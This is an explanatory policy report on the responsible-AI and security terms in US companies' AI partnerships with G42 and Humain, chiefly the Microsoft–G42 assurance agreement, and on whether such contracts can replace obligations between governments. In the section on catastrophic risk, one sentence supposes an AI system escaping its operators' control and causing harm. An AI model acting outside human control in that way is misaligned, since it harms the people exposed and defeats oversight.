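# Responsible-AI and security terms in Gulf AI partnerships, and whether they can replace obligations between governments

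## The companies, the chips and the kinds of promise involved

Since 2024, American technology companies have made a series of investment, cloud and chip agreements with state-backed artificial intelligence (AI) firms in the Gulf, mainly G42 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The Gulf firms get advanced chips and American software, and the American firms get customers and data-centre space. The US government controls exports of these chips and worries that China's military may end up using them, so some of the agreements include promises about security. Some also include promises about "responsible AI", a loose term for building and using AI safely, fairly and within the law.

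The companies have kept most of the contracts private, so outsiders know the promises mainly from press releases, published rules, news reports and letters from legislators. Whether the companies' promises can replace similar ones between governments depends on who has promised what to whom, and on what happens when someone breaks a promise.

### Who the companies are

G42 runs data centres, sells cloud services and builds AI models, including the Arabic-language model Jais. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is a brother of the UAE's president and, according to Fortune's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024), the country's national security adviser. Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* reports that he also chairs both a sovereign wealth fund with over $1 trillion and the council responsible for Abu Dhabi's AI policy.

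G42's ownership is less clear than its management. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, took a stake in 2020 (The National, *UAE's Mubadala takes stake in Abu Dhabi AI firm Group 42*). The American private equity firm Silver Lake later invested on undisclosed terms (Silver Lake, 2021). In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake of unstated size and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. In a letter requesting an investigation into conflicts of interest behind US chip approvals, House Oversight Democrats (2026) call Sheikh Tahnoon the controlling shareholder. The investors' announcements do not include enough figures to check that claim.

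Humain's ownership is simpler because the Saudi state controls both of its shareholders. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched the company in May 2025, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Since 1 November 2026, PIF has held 51% and Saudi Aramco, the national oil company, 49%. Aramco is paying about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026 and contributing computing assets, according to Abdel Azim's *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (2026). The kingdom's National Infrastructure Fund has also agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million for chips and power lines, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*.

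Most of their American partners are chipmakers or hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google that run very large cloud data centres in many countries. Microsoft owns shares in G42, supplies its cloud services and is represented on its board, which bears on how eagerly it would pursue G42 over a broken promise. Amazon's cloud division is putting more than $5 billion into a cluster of data centres with Humain, according to the OECD's *HumAIn* (2026). Nvidia has agreed to supply Humain with up to about 27,000 processors, as EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reported. AMD's chips already serve customers in Saudi Arabia through a joint venture with Humain and the network company Cisco, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, falls outside both groups because it supplies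 AI models.

### Why chips, weights and licences matter

Developers train and run advanced AI on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Training a leading model takes thousands of GPUs wired together in a cluster. Running the finished model for customers takes more, with the number depending on demand. The cluster's operator decides who may use it to train or run models.

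Chips are bulky, use a lot of power and can be counted. Humain's order from Nvidia comes to 84 megawatts for 27,000 GPUs, or roughly three kilowatts each. At that ratio, the 3 gigawatts Humain plans for 2030 would power somewhat under a million chips, though the actual number will depend on which chips it buys and what else uses power at the sites.

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware. Stolen weights are harder to recover than a stolen chip because the thief can keep copying them. In January 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a now-defunct rule, placed the weights of the largest models under export control alongside the chips. It told American cloud companies to treat it as a warning sign when a customer from outside a list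 of favoured countries wanted help training such a model, because the weights could easily cross a border afterwards.

OpenAI's models answer queries for Abu Dhabi's government on GPUs inside UAE data centres, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026). A machine has to load a model's weights to run it, so the weights of these American models must already be in the UAE in some form.

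An export licence is permission from the US Commerce Department to send controlled goods abroad, usually with conditions. American export law also covers chips from foreign factories when the makers rely on American technology or equipment, so a Gulf buyer cannot avoid US controls by ordering from Taiwan. This gives American companies bargaining power, because a Gulf firm that cannot get chips without an American exporter, or without a hyperscaler that Washington trusts, has good reason to accept the American company's terms.

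Under a July 2026 Commerce Department rule, G42 and its cloud arm Core42 no longer need individual licences to receive top-end chips, though most other buyers in the UAE still do, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). The arrangement lapses in April 2027 unless the two become US companies or Commerce renews it. The rule probably weakens Microsoft's hold over G42, which no longer needs a hyperscaler to get chips, and strengthens the US government's, at least until the deadline. The UAE also has leverage, because it has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States and hosts American military bases that have become more important during the war with Iran.

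### One promise in four forms

Suppose that G42 runs a cluster in Abu Dhabi and someone wants a promise that users from China's military will stay off it. The worry has a history. In January 2024 the chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, in *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), alleged that G42 did business with Chinese military companies and with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications maker. He asked Commerce to consider putting G42 on the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign parties that need special permission to receive American goods. The promise could take any of these forms:

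| Form | What the promise would be | Who owes it to whom | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | G42 agrees with Microsoft to refuse such users | One company to another | Microsoft can claim damages, suspend its services, end the contract or let the matter pass |
| Licence condition | Commerce releases the chips on condition that no such user gets access | The exporter and the recipient to the US government | Commerce can withdraw the permission, impose fines or blacklist the offender, and prosecutors can bring charges |
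| Voluntary public pledge | G42 announces that it will turn such users away | G42 to the public, in which nobody gains a legal claim | Critics complain, and partners and regulators may lose trust |
| State obligation | The UAE undertakes to the United States to keep such users off clusters on its territory | One government to another | The United States can protest, demand redress or suspend its side of the bargain |

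Contract terms between firms ("company terms") can be very exact. They can specify which logs G42 must keep and which staff may read them. But the firms can later soften these terms without anyone else's consent, unless the contract or a regulator requires it. Microsoft described its 2024 deal as backed by a "binding agreement" that gives assurances to the American and Emirati governments. That agreement, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement (IGAA), is a contract between Microsoft and G42. The two governments were consulted on it, but that did not make them parties, and outsiders to a contract generally cannot enforce it.

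A contract also binds only the parties that sign it, which may not include a data centre's tenants. Nebius, a cloud company, has a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 megawatts at a site that Humain is developing, and Nebius has customers of its own. A promise by Humain about Chinese military users would do little there unless Nebius accepted the same duty and ran its own know-your-customer checks, which establish who is really using a service, both before supply begins and while it continues.

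The 2025 Commerce rule offers a model for wording a licence condition, although G42 would have faced other procedures because the UAE was not among the rule's favoured countries. The rule required certain recipients of chips to sign a certificate before the first shipment. They agreed not to pass the chips to any user prohibited by American export law, including military users in China. In a separate clause, they agreed not to rent out the chips to companies from outside the favoured countries for training the largest models. The ban on passing on chips does not obviously cover a Chinese officer who uses them remotely from Beijing. The rental clause, on its face, would cover him only if he trained a very large model, not if he merely ran one.

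G42 has already given something close to the voluntary pledge. Before the Microsoft deal it said that it would cut ties with Chinese hardware suppliers, and in December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, gave the reason: "We cannot work with both sides." Nobody could have sued G42 for changing its mind. The statement still had some force, because a company that hopes for American chips has a lot to lose by going back on it, and because an outsider could in principle check whether the Chinese equipment had been removed. Two later pledges are vaguer, and it is hard to say what conduct would break either one. At its year-end meeting in 2025 G42's board said that the company would "expand safety frameworks", according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of a "shared commitment to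 safety, accessibility and responsible innovation" with the UAE, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026).

A state obligation would bind the UAE regardless of who owned the cluster. To comply, the government would have to make rules for every operator in the country, including those with no American partner, and the obligation would still apply if G42 were sold to foreign owners. It would be hard to enforce, because no court can hear such a dispute unless both governments have accepted its authority. Governments also often sign memoranda and joint statements that they do not intend to be legally binding, and these are closer to public pledges.

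One act can breach several of these promises at once, and one kind of promise can be written into another. If Commerce makes compliance with a company contract a condition of a licence, a breach that Microsoft might have forgiven becomes a matter for the US government. The same person can also be involved in both company and government promises, as Sheikh Tahnoon chairs the company that would sign the contract and advises the state that would sign the treaty. According to Outlook India's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, a CIA operative had advised him on what G42 must do to win Washington's trust.

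### What counts as catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass harm from AI, which could happen if people use a model to prepare a biological, chemical or cyber attack, or if an AI system acts outside human control. Public discussion of the Gulf deals often fails to separate this risk from other concerns that call for different remedies.

Chip diversion happens when hardware, or access to it, reaches a user whom the exporting country has barred. Espionage is the theft of weights, designs or data. According to Fortune, G42 has faced accusations of this kind, including a claim that it could have collected Americans' genetic material for the Chinese government. Everyday responsible-AI concerns are separate from both and include a lending model that treats one nationality worse than another, or a hospital system that exposes patients' records. A company can greatly reduce these harms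 without making a mass-casualty attack any less likely.

The categories overlap. A thief who copies the weights of a very capable model can remove its safeguards and use it for an attack, so protection against espionage also lowers one catastrophic risk. Diverted chips could help a hostile military build such a model.

Checks on who uses the Abu Dhabi cluster do not determine what its models can do or what users do with them. Even if G42 kept out every Chinese military user, as it promised, a laboratory worker with a clean record and a genuine Emirati address could still ask a model for help with a pathogen. A model that escaped its operators' control could cause harm without a hostile customer. The promise could also fail without causing a catastrophe, for instance if a Chinese army office gained access and used a chatbot to schedule lorries.

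### Main dates, April 2024 to November 2026

- 16 April 2024: Microsoft and G42 announce the $1.5 billion investment and the IGAA.
- 13 January 2025: Commerce issues its rule on chips and model weights, now defunct.
- May 2025: PIF launches Humain. President Trump approves the export of 500,000 advanced chips to the UAE, by the account of House Oversight Democrats.
- November 2025: G42's board hails a Microsoft investment of $15.2 billion.
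- July 2026: Commerce gives G42 and Core42 licence-free access to top-end chips until April 2027.
- 2 September 2026: Evertiq reports that the AMD, Cisco and Humain venture is serving customers, with a target of up to 1 gigawatt by 2030.
- 21–22 October 2026: Humain enlarges its Nvidia order and signs the preliminary agreement with Nebius.
- 1 November 2026: Aramco completes its purchase of 49% of Humain.
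- 2 November 2026: The National reports a five-year agreement between OpenAI and Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, on the use of AI in government, business and education.
- 9 November 2026: Humain secures the loans from the National Infrastructure Fund, a purely Saudi deal.

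## What the Microsoft–G42 agreement is known to require

Microsoft and G42 have kept the text of the IGAA private. Outsiders know parts of it from what Microsoft executives and American officials told reporters in April and May 2024, a joint statement by the companies that September, and a list of subjects the agreement covers, which Microsoft published in November 2025. Microsoft made or took part in most of these disclosures while it needed US government permission to ship chips to the UAE. It probably chose to describe the terms most likely to reassure Americans, and the public cannot check its descriptions against the contract.

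### The bargain

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in return for a minority stake and a board seat for Brad Smith. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft would get much of its investment back through G42's cloud fees, according to Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024). The move had begun in November 2023, according to the companies' joint statement, Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024), so the April deal enlarged an existing arrangement.

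The agreement gave G42 the use of advanced AI chips that it could not easily buy. G42 could sell Microsoft services that run on these chips and use computing power in Microsoft's own UAE data centre, according to an April 2024 New York Times report that ran in India as Deccan Herald's *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal*. Microsoft kept the chips, which nobody could sell in the country without an export licence.

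In return G42 would break with its Chinese suppliers, but it had promised the US government something similar before it signed with Microsoft. According to Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024), G42 negotiated in 2023 with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department. People familiar with the talks said that G42 agreed to reduce its presence in China or face possible punishment. That December its chief executive publicly chose the American side. In February 2024 G42 sold its holdings in Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and in April it agreed to remove Huawei's equipment from its systems.

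Accounts differ on how far G42 got in removing Huawei equipment, and none is based on a published inspection. In April 2024 American officials told the New York Times that G42 had agreed to remove Huawei technology. A month later The Circuit's *China hawks in Congress debate Microsoft-G42 deal* (2024), summarising a Politico report, said only that G42 had "signaled a willingness" to replace the hardware. Fortune (2024) reported that in June the White House technology adviser Tarun Chhabra praised the deal because it had pushed Huawei out. Pentagon officials still doubted that G42 would separate entirely from China, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by OODA Loop.

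It is hard to credit the contract with G42's turn away from China, because Commerce had already obtained that promise in the 2023 understanding by threatening to punish G42. The IGAA may still have been useful by making the promise more precise and giving Microsoft a way to check it.

### Two companies and their home governments

The word "intergovernmental" in the agreement's name refers to the governments that receive the companies' assurances. Each company must give security assurances to its own government, Microsoft to the United States and G42 to the UAE, according to a May 2024 Reuters interview with Smith, published by Free Malaysia Today as *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*. At that time, the two governments had no agreement with each other on the transfer of sensitive technology. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, had travelled to the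 UAE twice to discuss security arrangements. She confirmed to the New York Times that the governments had signed no separate accord, and said that American officials had been "extensively briefed".

On this description, Washington cares most about what G42 does, but G42 gives its assurance to Abu Dhabi. Washington's assurance comes from Microsoft, which has a contract with G42. If American officials suspected that G42 was letting a barred customer onto its systems and wanted to use the IGAA, they would have to ask Microsoft to act. They could also use export controls, which do not depend on the contract.

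The looser joint statement of September 2024 refers to "the commitments made to the U.S. and UAE governments" and to oversight by both, without specifying who promised what to whom. G42 may therefore have made promises directly to the U.S. government, as it apparently did in 2023. Neither company has said what form the assurances take, which matters because a signed certificate would be much easier to hold a company to than a spoken assurance.

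Smith told Reuters that the provisions for the commerce secretary's approval were "informal", and that it was clear whether Raimondo approved. That may have worked well while she was in office, but the administration she served has since left, and her successors have little to go on unless somebody wrote the arrangement down.

Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had also consulted members of Congress and staff from both parties while drafting the agreement, and had changed the text in response to their suggestions. It did not say which clauses changed. Some legislators complained after the signing that the executive branch had not briefed them properly.

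A contract can bind the companies abroad, which is an advantage over a promise between the two states. Microsoft announced the IGAA as part of an effort to raise security across the "joint international infrastructure" of both firms. The companies have since announced a $1 billion investment in Kenya, and Microsoft executives named Turkey and Egypt as places where they might later transfer technology. An Emirati obligation about data centres in the UAE would not cover a site in Kenya unless the governments wrote it to do so. The companies have not published the IGAA's geographical scope, so it is uncertain whether the agreement covers every such site.

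### Customers and export controls

In November 2025, Microsoft gave the fullest list of the subjects the agreement covers: cybersecurity, physical security of sites, export controls, technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI and know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Both companies must meet or exceed US standards in these areas. The agreement may cover other subjects too, since Microsoft introduced the list with "such as". Microsoft did not name the standards, and US standards in some of these areas were limited. For example, when the companies signed, US regulators had proposed a KYC rule for cloud services but had not brought it into force.

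The IGAA has its own know-your-customer rule. Microsoft executives told Reuters that G42 must determine who is using Microsoft's technology and must not let Chinese firms use it to train AI models. This rule went further than the law required at the time, and a company could start applying it without waiting for a regulator.

How much the ban on training covers depends on definitions that the companies have not released. If a Shenzhen developer set up a subsidiary in Dubai and asked G42 for computing power, a good customer check would find the parent company, but G42 would still need a rule on whether an Emirati-registered subsidiary counts as a Chinese firm. If the subsidiary wanted to run a finished model for paying users, the ban as Microsoft described it would not apply, because running a model is not training, but American export law might. The New York Times gave sales to companies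 that China sets up in the region as an example of a leak that would go against American policy, so this kind of case was already familiar when the companies signed.

Both duties, as Microsoft described them, apply to Microsoft's technology. That mattered less in 2024, when G42 had hardly any other way to get advanced American chips in the UAE. Now that G42 no longer needs individual licences, it could buy a cluster from Nvidia and run it without Microsoft software. The KYC rule and the training ban might not apply to that cluster, which could be a large part of G42's business. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that G42 wanted 10 to 100 times more data-centre capacity than its agreement with Microsoft provided for.

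The agreement also requires G42 to comply with American regulations as they change. The companies therefore do not have to rewrite the contract whenever the Commerce Department issues a new rule, and a breach of those regulations is also a breach of contract. However, if the United States relaxes its regulations, G42's duties under the contract relax too. When Commerce abandoned its January 2025 rule on chips and model weights, any contractual duty that G42 would have owed because of that rule presumably disappeared.

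The companies describe another of G42's restrictions on customers differently, as a matter of "corporate policy". According to their joint statement, G42 and its affiliates do no business with anyone on the US government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines several American lists of foreign parties under export restrictions or sanctions. The policy is broader than the training ban because it covers the whole G42 group and all its dealings, but narrower because a Chinese company that no American agency has listed may still do business with G42. G42 adopted the policy in 2024 and could presumably drop it without Microsoft's consent, unless the IGAA contains a matching term.

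### Chinese equipment, foreign militaries and surveillance

The New York Times reported four more terms on the day of the announcement. G42 would stop using Huawei telecommunications equipment, which American officials feared could give Chinese intelligence agencies access. It would also seek permission before sharing its technologies with other governments or militaries, and would not use the technology for surveillance. Microsoft would be able to audit how G42 used its technology. The newspaper interviewed both Smith and Raimondo but did not attribute these terms to either. The terms do not appear in the companies' joint statement of September 2024 or in Microsoft's November 2025 account.

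The surveillance ban would be a serious restriction on a company like G42. The New York Times described surveillance as one of G42's fields and reported that its chief executive, Peng Xiao, had led a firm involved in ToTok, a messaging app that American intelligence agencies considered an Emirati spying tool. But "surveillance" can cover both reading a dissident's messages and, on some definitions, using software to count cars at a junction or match faces at an airport. Without the contract's definition, it is impossible to tell how much of its former business G42 gave up.

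The report also did not identify who grants permission under the permission rule, so it is unclear whether Microsoft can decide alone or has to ask Commerce. The rule's reference to "other" governments may leave out the UAE's own. If so, G42 could share technology with the Emirati armed forces without asking anyone. The Emirati state is a major customer of the partnership. Microsoft's Copilot assistant was on the computers of 35,000 Abu Dhabi government employees by July 2026, according to Semafor's *Microsoft deepens AI ties with UAE to automate government work* (2026).

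An audit could settle some of these doubts, at least for Microsoft. In November 2025 Microsoft described a "strong compliance infrastructure" that draws on auditing standards, but it did not report any particular audit or its results. The 2024 report also leaves unclear whether Microsoft can inspect everything G42 runs or only G42's use of Microsoft's products.

The public knows even less about the remaining security terms. The companies have disclosed little about data protection beyond the fact that the agreement covers it. On cybersecurity, G42 is adopting Microsoft's practices, which may well make it safer, but those practices had not kept out the kind of attacker that Washington was worried about. In March 2024, an American review board sharply criticised Microsoft over a break-in that gave Chinese attackers access to data from top US officials.

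### Responsible-AI policies and the compliance committee

In September 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced that G42 was adopting Microsoft's responsible-AI policies, and linked this to their partnership and their commitments to the two governments. The policies cover the design and use of AI applications, and include plans for safety and cybersecurity during model training and deployment. They also require red-teaming, in which testers attack a system or try to misuse it so that its developer can fix the weaknesses they find.

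This gives the vague phrase "responsible AI" some content. A G42 developer who releases a model without any red-teaming would be ignoring a procedure that the company has publicly accepted. The policies cover both firms' generative AI models and applications, which would include Jais, G42's Arabic model. That scope should also include the AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step office tasks) that Microsoft and G42's subsidiary Inception42 now offer to governments, as described in Zawya's *Inception42 and Microsoft move agentic AI from pilots to government*. The UAE wants such agents involved in half of federal government operations within two years.

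The announcement did not specify how much testing is enough, what result would stop a release, or who would decide. The companies say red-teaming is meant to harden systems against "probing, testing and attacks". Such a test might look for a prompt that makes a customer-service assistant reveal private records, but it need not measure whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. G42 addresses severe risks from its most capable models in a separate published policy, its frontier safety framework.

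It is also uncertain which version of the policies G42 has to follow. Microsoft wrote them for itself and can revise them. If the IGAA refers to whatever policies Microsoft has at the time, Microsoft can change G42's duties by revising them. If it refers to a fixed version, the duties stay the same even as the technology changes. In September 2024 the companies said G42 was still adopting the policies, and Microsoft did not report in its November 2025 account that G42 had finished.

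A joint compliance committee meets quarterly, and the two companies' teams review progress weekly. The weekly meetings could catch practical problems early, such as a delayed migration or a customer whose ownership is unclear, and the committee could take up disputes the teams cannot settle. But the companies have not disclosed who sits on the committee or whether it can order G42 to do anything. They speak of "support and oversight" by both governments, which could mean that officials read the committee's minutes or only that there is an occasional phone call. If the committee includes only employees of the two firms, every member works for a company that profits when the partnership grows.

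### The second phase

Raimondo said at the time that the April 2024 agreement authorised no transfer of AI models or GPUs. Smith told Reuters in May that a second phase could follow, in which the companies would export chips and model weights. He gave no firm timetable for that phase, which would need the Commerce Department's approval. The Circuit reported that the companies were then in initial talks on a follow-on agreement that could bring advanced American-designed chips to G42.

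Weights were the harder technical problem. A company can encrypt them in storage and in transit over a network, but in May 2024 there was no workable way to keep them encrypted while a machine used them to answer a query. Smith thought the promising methods were at least a year away. Until then, someone with enough access to a running machine might be able to copy the weights.

One option Microsoft considered was a "vault within a vault", which would physically separate the part of a data centre that holds the AI chips and weights from the rest of the building and let only certain people in. A technician could then repair the cooling system without coming near the machines that run the model. The separation would protect less against attackers who break in over the network or staff who are allowed inside the vault.

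The chips have since arrived, though by a different route from the one Smith described. Nover (2024), citing Axios, reported in December 2024 that the US government had let Microsoft send advanced chips to one of Microsoft's own facilities in the UAE. The Trump administration granted more licences in September 2025, again for Microsoft's data centres. In Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025), a Microsoft executive called that approval a "first step" towards the same access for other American firms and possibly for G42.

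G42 gained its own access through the Commerce rule of July 2026. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), gives Microsoft and seven other American companies the same licence-free access, but without an expiry date. In explaining the rule, Commerce cited the UAE's military co-operation, its system of trade controls and a technology framework that the two governments had agreed in May 2025, but did not mention the IGAA.

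Smith had argued that the partnership helped prepare the ground. In July 2025 he presented the American–Emirati deal as a template for other countries and pointed to the controls Microsoft and G42 had set up, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Microsoft President Hopes US Builds on AI Chip Deal With UAE* (2025). He may be right, since officials had watched Microsoft run restricted chips in the UAE for some months and so had more than a promise to judge by. But he had a commercial interest in making that argument, and the official explanation is based on dealings between the two states.

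It is unclear whether Microsoft has transferred model weights to G42, as the second phase could have involved. Neither company has publicly confirmed a transfer. By November 2025 Microsoft was using its chips in the UAE to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others as well as its own, so some American weights were already in the country. But Microsoft can run a model in its own data centre and sell G42 the outputs without giving it the weights.

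The companies have not confirmed that anyone built the vault, either. The closest publicly known equivalent is the "regulated and monitored environment" for American technology described in the September 2024 statement. G42 calls its controls the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), and they also restrict who can get near the chips. The companies have not explained whether the RTE grew out of Smith's idea. Microsoft's licences also came with security conditions, so Microsoft may now have a duty to Commerce to provide some of the protection that Smith expected to negotiate with G42.

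### The Responsible AI Future Foundation

In September 2024, Microsoft and G42 announced plans to found and fund a centre for responsible AI in Abu Dhabi, with the endorsement of the emirate's AI council. It opened in February 2025 as the Responsible AI Future Foundation, with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) as its research partner. The founders launched it at the UAE embassy in Paris, on the eve of an international AI summit. According to *Abu Dhabi’s G42 and Microsoft launch Responsible AI Foundation* (Rose, 2025), the foundation was to employ 15 research professors from the university and write guidance for energy, finance and health.

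At the launch, G42 described a research programme on safety methods, reducing bias and explaining how AI systems reach their results. A second programme would produce models for assessing risk, tools for technical audits, external ethics boards and guidelines that regulators or companies could adapt to local needs. The foundation's first hire was Laura Haaber Ihle, a specialist in AI ethics and governance.

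By November 2025 the foundation had co-hosted the first Abu Dhabi Global AI Summit with G42, Microsoft and GZERO Media. Microsoft wrote then that the foundation was doing research and developing frameworks, but did not name a finished standard or tool. The foundation may have published work that Microsoft left out, or may have published some since.

Microsoft presents the foundation as separate from the IGAA, and nothing in the foundation's announced programme lets it inspect G42 or punish a breach. The foundation also depends on the companies whose conduct its standards would describe, since Microsoft and G42 pay for it and Inception, a G42 company, leads its programme. An external ethics board could make it more independent if the members came from outside and could publish their objections. The foundation can still be useful without power over its founders. For example, a hospital in Nairobi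 buying a diagnostic system could use a good audit tool whoever wrote it.

### Changes since 2024

Neither company has publicly announced an amendment to the IGAA since the joint statement of September 2024. In September 2026 Microsoft announced a "new framework" for the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar, as Combs (2026), in *Microsoft announces technology framework with UAE, Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia*, reported from the UN General Assembly. The framework covers four countries, while the IGAA concerns one partner, and whether and how it affects the IGAA is an open question.

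A change in G42's ownership would affect the IGAA more directly. EnterpriseAM says nobody is sure how G42 could meet Commerce's April 2027 deadline for becoming a US company, and notes that Bloomberg had reported exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. G42 has said only that it already has substantial American ties and keeps its options under review. Under the IGAA, each company gives assurances to its own government. If G42 became a US company, that government would presumably be the United States for both companies, and neither would be giving assurances to the UAE. The parties could rewrite the agreement, or it may already provide for a change of control.

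The table sorts the known and missing terms by the quality of the evidence for them. A statement by a party to the agreement is the better evidence, but it is still a summary by someone with an interest in how it looks.

| Term | Standing | Who disclosed it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Assurances to the American and Emirati governments | Stated by a party | Microsoft, April 2024 |
| American standards or better in the listed areas | Stated by a party | Microsoft, November 2025 |
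| KYC for users of Microsoft's technology | Stated by a party | Microsoft executives in Free Malaysia Today, May 2024 |
| No training of models by Chinese firms on that technology | Stated by a party | Microsoft executives in Free Malaysia Today, May 2024 |
| Compliance with American regulations as they change | Stated by a party | Microsoft executives in Free Malaysia Today, May 2024 |
| Financial penalties, enforceable by arbitration in London | Stated by a party | Microsoft in Free Malaysia Today, May 2024 |
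| G42's adoption of Microsoft's responsible-AI policies, including red-teaming | Stated by both parties | Microsoft and G42, September 2024 |
| Quarterly compliance committee and weekly reviews | Stated by both parties as practice; whether the IGAA requires them is unknown | Microsoft and G42, September 2024 |
| No business with anyone on the Consolidated Screening List | Stated by both parties, as G42's corporate policy | Microsoft and G42, September 2024 |
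| Removal of Huawei telecommunications equipment | Reported by the press | New York Times in Deccan Herald, April 2024 |
| Permission before sharing technology with other governments or militaries | Reported by the press | New York Times in Deccan Herald, April 2024 |
| No use of the technology for surveillance | Reported by the press | New York Times in Deccan Herald, April 2024 |
| Microsoft's right to audit G42's use of its technology | Reported by the press | New York Times in Deccan Herald, April 2024 |
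| Protection of model weights | Unknown | Smith called it unsettled in Free Malaysia Today, May 2024 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities, and results that would block a release | Unknown | Nobody |
| Duration, amendment, termination and change of ownership | Unknown | Nobody |

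## What the later partnerships with Humain and G42 say

The Microsoft–G42 model has not visibly spread. Since May 2025, American companies have announced a series of large projects with Humain, and G42 has started one with OpenAI, but none of the partners described anything like the IGAA when announcing the main deals. They often call their data centres secure and occasionally mention responsible AI, without accepting a specific duty, naming anyone who will check on them or mentioning a penalty. The unpublished contracts may be stricter.

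### The deals since May 2025

Nvidia and AMD announced agreements with Humain on 13 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Saudi Arabia. Humain planned to install several hundred thousand Nvidia GPUs over five years in data centres of up to 500 megawatts, starting with an 18,000-GPU supercomputer (NVIDIA, 2025). By November the plan had grown to as many as 600,000 GPUs within three years, some in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. AMD and Humain agreed to invest up to $10 billion in a further 500 megawatts (AMD, 2025). AMD would supply the chips and software, and Humain would handle the buildings, power and fibre links.

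AMD and Cisco went further that November and agreed to invest in a joint venture with Humain as its exclusive technology partners, according to AMD (2025). The venture's next phase, of up to 250 megawatts, should begin in 2027, according to AMD (2026). Humain also plans 200 megawatts of data centres that will run finished models on equipment from Qualcomm, another American chip designer (Qualcomm, 2025).

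Amazon and Humain plan to "provide, deploy and manage" up to 150,000 AI chips, some from Nvidia and some designed by Amazon, in an "AI Zone" in Riyadh, according to Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025). Customers around the world could use the chips to train and run models. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, praised the deal's "groundbreaking commercial model", but the companies did not explain how it works.

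Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, has a framework agreement with Humain and the Saudi state, according to xAI's *Grok goes Global with KSA* (2025). The partners will design, build and operate data centres together and offer Grok to "every public and private entity" in the country. One site will have 500 megawatts of Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). It is meant for both training and running frontier models, the most capable kind, according to Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN*. The Saudi state made this agreement with a company, so on the published description it has promised the US government nothing through it.

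The largest project in the UAE is Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* named G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank as partners, and scheduled the first 200 megawatts for 2026. G42 builds the cluster and OpenAI and Oracle operate it, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), an official Emirati account on mohamedbinzayed.ae. The UAE also agreed to invest in OpenAI's data centres in the United States.

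Humain has also made deals with developers outside the United States. The Canadian company Cohere will get at least 50 megawatts of computing power for its next models by the end of 2027, Zawya reported. The companies announced the deal while Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was visiting Saudi Arabia. Humain also has an agreement with the French developer Mistral on "sovereign" AI, which a country can run under its own control, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*. Humain hopes to supply 6% of the world's AI computing power by 2034, according to Fortune (2025), so the terms it accepts could affect many users outside Saudi Arabia.

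### Six questions about each deal

The table compares the main announcements with what Microsoft and G42 have disclosed about the IGAA. "Silent" means the partners mentioned no such duty when they announced the deal, though the contract may still contain one.

| Deal | Contract published with the announcement? | Security duty | Responsible-AI duty | Duty on severe model risks | Compliance body or audit | Penalty for breach |
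|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42, IGAA (2024) | No | Stated | Stated | Silent | Stated: joint committee | Stated: financial penalties, through arbitration |
| Nvidia–Humain (May 2025) | No | Silent; infrastructure described as "secure" | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| AMD–Humain, later with Cisco (May 2025 to August 2026) | No | Silent; infrastructure described as "secure" | Silent; named only as a business risk to AMD | Silent | Silent | Silent |
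| Amazon–Humain (May and November 2025) | No | Silent; security described as a quality of the service | Silent; "responsible AI" described as a product feature | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| xAI–Humain and Saudi Arabia (November 2025) | No | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
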